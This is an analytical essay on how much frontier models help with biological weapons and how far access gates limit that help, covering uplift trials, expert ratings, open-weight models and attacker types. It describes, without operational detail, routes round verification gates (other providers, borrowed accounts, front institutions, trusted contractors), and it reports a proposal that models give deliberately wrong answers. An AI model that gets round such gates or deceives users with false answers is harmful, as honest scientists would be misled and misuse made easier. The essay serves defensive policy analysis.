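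The 2025 trial showed that a higher test score doesn't translate directly into laboratory success. The trial probably still gives a fair idea of how hard this work is for beginners, since newer models don't improve anyone's manual skill. It is weaker evidence about the advice a beginner would get now. Wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles in 2025, and Mythos 5.1 designs RNA sequences, a related task, as well as the best specialists that one biotechnology company has tested. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a substantial effect, or find that beginners now get stuck at the next step instead.

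No trial of that size with 2026 models seems to have appeared. METR would like one about every six months, to check whether results on cheaper tests carry over to the laboratory. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is not much for an AI company, but it took four people more than a year to set up and run. The models in each trial would still be out of date by the time anyone read the results.

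### What models add for trained biologists

No large laboratory trial seems to have included experienced biologists, so the evidence about them comes from written plans. Anthropic found in 2025 that people using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. Anthropic's later tests use harder tasks and people with doctorates.

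In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Working alone as an agent, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures over five attempts, so the biologists added little to the quality of the written protocols.

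Nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and the best one contained two critical mistakes. Such a protocol is useless to someone who can't find the mistakes, but it could save an experienced virologist several weeks.

In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. But specialists who worked with the model in Anthropic's expert testing consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic says this supports its view that the model multiplies abilities people already have, though the expert testing had no comparison group of specialists working without the model.

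Anthropic asks these specialists to rate its models' help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). More than a dozen tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median score of 2, meaning that its help saves an expert meaningful time. In September the biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 also gave a median score of 2. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few testers, one person's scenario or patience can change the results.

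The most worrying result came from a defensive exercise in which Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, asked five teams to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired someone skilled at using language models with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

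If the same is true of attacks, a group with money and ordinary biologists could manage with fewer rare specialists. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of the generalists' success was due to it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though they hadn't tried it that way.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training, but has concluded that the model can't yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. In April the company defined the threshold for new weapons as significantly helping expert-backed teams, and admitted that on a very literal reading many models had already passed it. By September it had rewritten the definition. The new wording is clearer, but Anthropic is in a poor position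 to reassure others because it sets the thresholds, runs the tests and revises the wording itself.

### Ways round the gate

Verification restricts access only to help that the provider withholds from unverified users. If the public version of a model answers an attacker's question, the attacker has no reason to apply for the restricted one. In 2025, 89.6% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, even though some tasks were close to dangerous subjects. Some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

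Trying another provider is the easiest alternative, because models differ so much in which hazardous questions they answer. A national law could block some alternatives, but not those in other countries.

Someone could also use another person's account, with or without that person's knowledge. An identity check establishes only who opened the account. Providers can look for sudden changes in location or subject, and the account's owner may notice unfamiliar activity. The scientists who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it show that people can get around access controls even when the provider is looking for evasion.

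Setting up a front institution takes more money and patience, because someone has to invent a company or laboratory that can pass a background check. Most novices couldn't do this, but a state could. More careful checks help, since every extra document or visit is another chance to detect the deception.

The last route is to be someone the provider already trusts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people hired by outside vendors to rate the models' answers had access to the platforms. Many of the vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less expert attackers that Anthropic worries about.

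This shows how vetting can fail when a company leaves it to others, though it doesn't show that any contractor misused the models. OpenAI's programmes for biologists also leave much of the checking to customers. A university probably knows its virologists much better than a staffing vendor knows its temporary workers, but a provider that has never tested an institution's checks is guessing how good they are.

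### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are the most important substitute because no provider can withdraw them. The best recent estimate, from SecureBio, is that closed models lead open ones by about four months. On that estimate, a downloadable model about as capable as June's GPT-5.6 Sol would have appeared around the end of October 2026, and one matching September's Mythos 5.1 would appear around January 2027.

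Those dates are rough, because a model can catch up on published tests and still be worse at the long, untidy tasks that matter in a laboratory, and a single average is a poor measure of any particular skill. There doesn't seem to be a public comparison of how much the best open and closed models of late 2026 help people with real laboratory work. But even if the gap is a year, a user licence for any particular level of ability would soon restrict an ability that people could get by downloading an open model.

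Even open-weight models present some obstacles to users. A novice would probably have to rent access to a large one from a hosting company, which might keep its own records. A trained scientist could make do with a smaller model because they can spot its mistakes. A state can buy the computers to run the largest model privately and train it further on its own data.

Developers could make the open models less useful to attackers by removing hazardous material from the training data, which had some success with the biology models Evo 2 and ESM3.

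Filtering has also shown promise in ordinary language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed normally on other subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about such threats. However, the models could use the information if someone supplied it with the question. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who doesn't know what to look for more than a scientist who can supply the relevant papers. These models were also far smaller than frontier models, which may be able to work out more of what was filtered out.

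Filtering training data works best on facts that have few uses beyond work with dangerous pathogens. No developer wants to remove general skills such as reasoning, planning and reading papers, and these will keep improving even in models trained without virology textbooks.

### Four kinds of attacker

Novices have the most to gain from a model, because they start with so little. They are also the easiest to keep out, because they have no institution to vouch for them, no relevant publications and no project that would make sense to a reviewer. If refused access, they can turn to other chatbots, open-weight models on rented computers, and videos. A weaker model would help them less, because it makes more mistakes, which novices can't recognise. But most novices would fail in the laboratory even with the best model, so a scheme that stops many of them may not prevent many attacks.

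An access scheme may matter most against a trained scientist working alone. They know enough to catch many of a model's errors, and the model can fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Anthropic's testers thought that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own subject. A scientist who has left academia or works in an unrelated job may fail the institutional check, but one who still has a university post looks much like an honest applicant. Without access, they can still read the literature, ask former colleagues and get useful work out of an imperfect open-weight model.

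An insider at an approved institution has already been cleared for access, as Bruce Ivins probably would have been. Monitoring might still detect questions that stray from the approved project, but an insider whose approved work is close to the attack wouldn't need to stray far. Insiders also have the best substitutes for the model, including experienced colleagues, the laboratory's own protocols and perhaps the pathogen itself, so the model mostly saves them time.

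State programmes vary, and a country with an established one already has specialists and secret laboratories. It could use an open-weight model without any provider knowing, set up a front institution to get access, or try to steal a closed model's weights. Feldman and colleagues accept that their know-your-customer scheme isn't a complete defence against states.

A poorer state, or a wealthy group with no scientists of its own, may lack the specialists that a frontier model could partly replace. It would therefore gain more from access, and it might be worse at pretending to be a pharmaceutical company. The crop disease exercise suggests that such actors deserve more attention than they get.

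### Putting numbers on it

A simple calculation shows how these differences combine. For each kind of attacker, the share of misuse that a scheme prevents is roughly

prevented share = *r* × *b* × *u*,

where *r* is the share of attackers who rely on the gated model, *b* is the chance that the gate blocks them and *u* is the share of the model's help that they can't replace. All the inputs in this table are invented.

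| Attacker | Relies on the gated model (*r*) | Gate blocks them (*b*) | Help they can't replace (*u*) | Prevented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Trained scientist working alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Insider at a vetted institution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| State programme | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

With these numbers, the scheme prevents 36% of misuse by novices and 3% of misuse by insiders. Nobody has measured any of the inputs, so the ranking is more believable than the percentages.

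Once the gate works reasonably well, the share of help that attackers can't replace (*u*) matters most. Doubling any input doubles the prevented share, but some inputs have much more room to change. Checking novices perfectly would raise *b* from 0.9 to 1 and the prevented share only from 0.36 to 0.40. If better open-weight models cut *u* from 0.5 to 0.1, the prevented share would fall to about 0.07, and perfect checks would raise it only to 0.08.

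The calculation also treats all attackers in a group as equally dangerous. Suppose the would-be attackers are 100 novices, each with a 1% chance of success, and five insiders, each with a 20% chance. Without the scheme, each group would produce one successful attack on average. The scheme would prevent an average of 0.36 successful attacks by novices and 0.03 by insiders, reducing the expected total from 2 to 1.61, about a fifth. A company that counted only the people it had turned away would see many blocked novices and greatly overestimate this reduction.

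Losing part of a model's help may also matter more than the formula suggests. If an attack needs ten steps and the attacker can't manage one of them without the model, replacing 90% of the help isn't enough. But an expert who loses half of the help may just take longer. The formula therefore probably underestimates the effect on novices and overestimates it for experts.

### What a leaky barrier is worth

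Supporters of access schemes reply that a barrier can be useful even if some people get past it. Locks, passports and prescriptions all fail to stop some people, but few would abolish them. An access scheme might still delay an attack, make it more expensive or help investigators find the attacker.

Delay gives the attacker more time to be caught, fall out with accomplices or lose interest. Suppose, for illustration, that the police have a 5% chance each month of discovering a plot by other means. Four more months of preparation would give them another 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴). This benefit disappears if the attacker spends those months on something nobody can see, such as reading. Defenders can also use the time, for example to tighten checks on DNA orders.

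An access scheme also makes misuse more expensive. Someone who has to rent computers, find a willing account holder or invent a company must spend money and involve other people, any of whom might talk. This is a serious obstacle for an isolated novice with little money, but hardly one for a state.

The barrier can backfire by pushing careful attackers towards models that nobody monitors. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report used weaker Claude models because the classifiers blocked the work on stronger ones, and this left a record for Anthropic to find. If Anthropic had blocked the work everywhere, the researcher might have moved to an open-weight model, leaving Anthropic nothing to investigate. This is another reason a provider might sometimes prefer monitoring such work to refusing it, as long as the model is too weak to help much.

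Zhang and colleagues suggest the more drastic step of giving plausible but wrong answers instead of refusing. They think a determined user who is refused will look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer could waste their time. That might work on a novice, who would struggle to notice the mistake. But a provider can't reliably tell attackers from scientists. In the earlier invented example, 26 of every 27 accounts still flagged after a check against users' declared purposes were harmless, so the provider would mostly be giving false information to honest biologists. Some of them might use that information in a laboratory with real pathogens.

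Attribution, or finding out who was responsible, is most useful against insiders, the people the gate is worst at stopping. The FBI took nearly seven years to name Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters. If a similar insider had asked a hosted model for help under a verified account, investigators could have compared the records of a fairly small number of approved scientists. Such records might prevent a second attack, clear innocent colleagues sooner, and discourage an insider who hoped to get away with it.

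States have reason to fear attribution too, since it could bring sanctions or retaliation. But a record that leads to a front company doesn't prove which government was behind it, and a programme that runs its own copy of an open-weight model leaves no record with a provider. Attribution also depends on how long the provider keeps its logs. If it deletes them after 30 days and the attacker spends a year in the laboratory after asking the last question, the logs will be gone before the attack.
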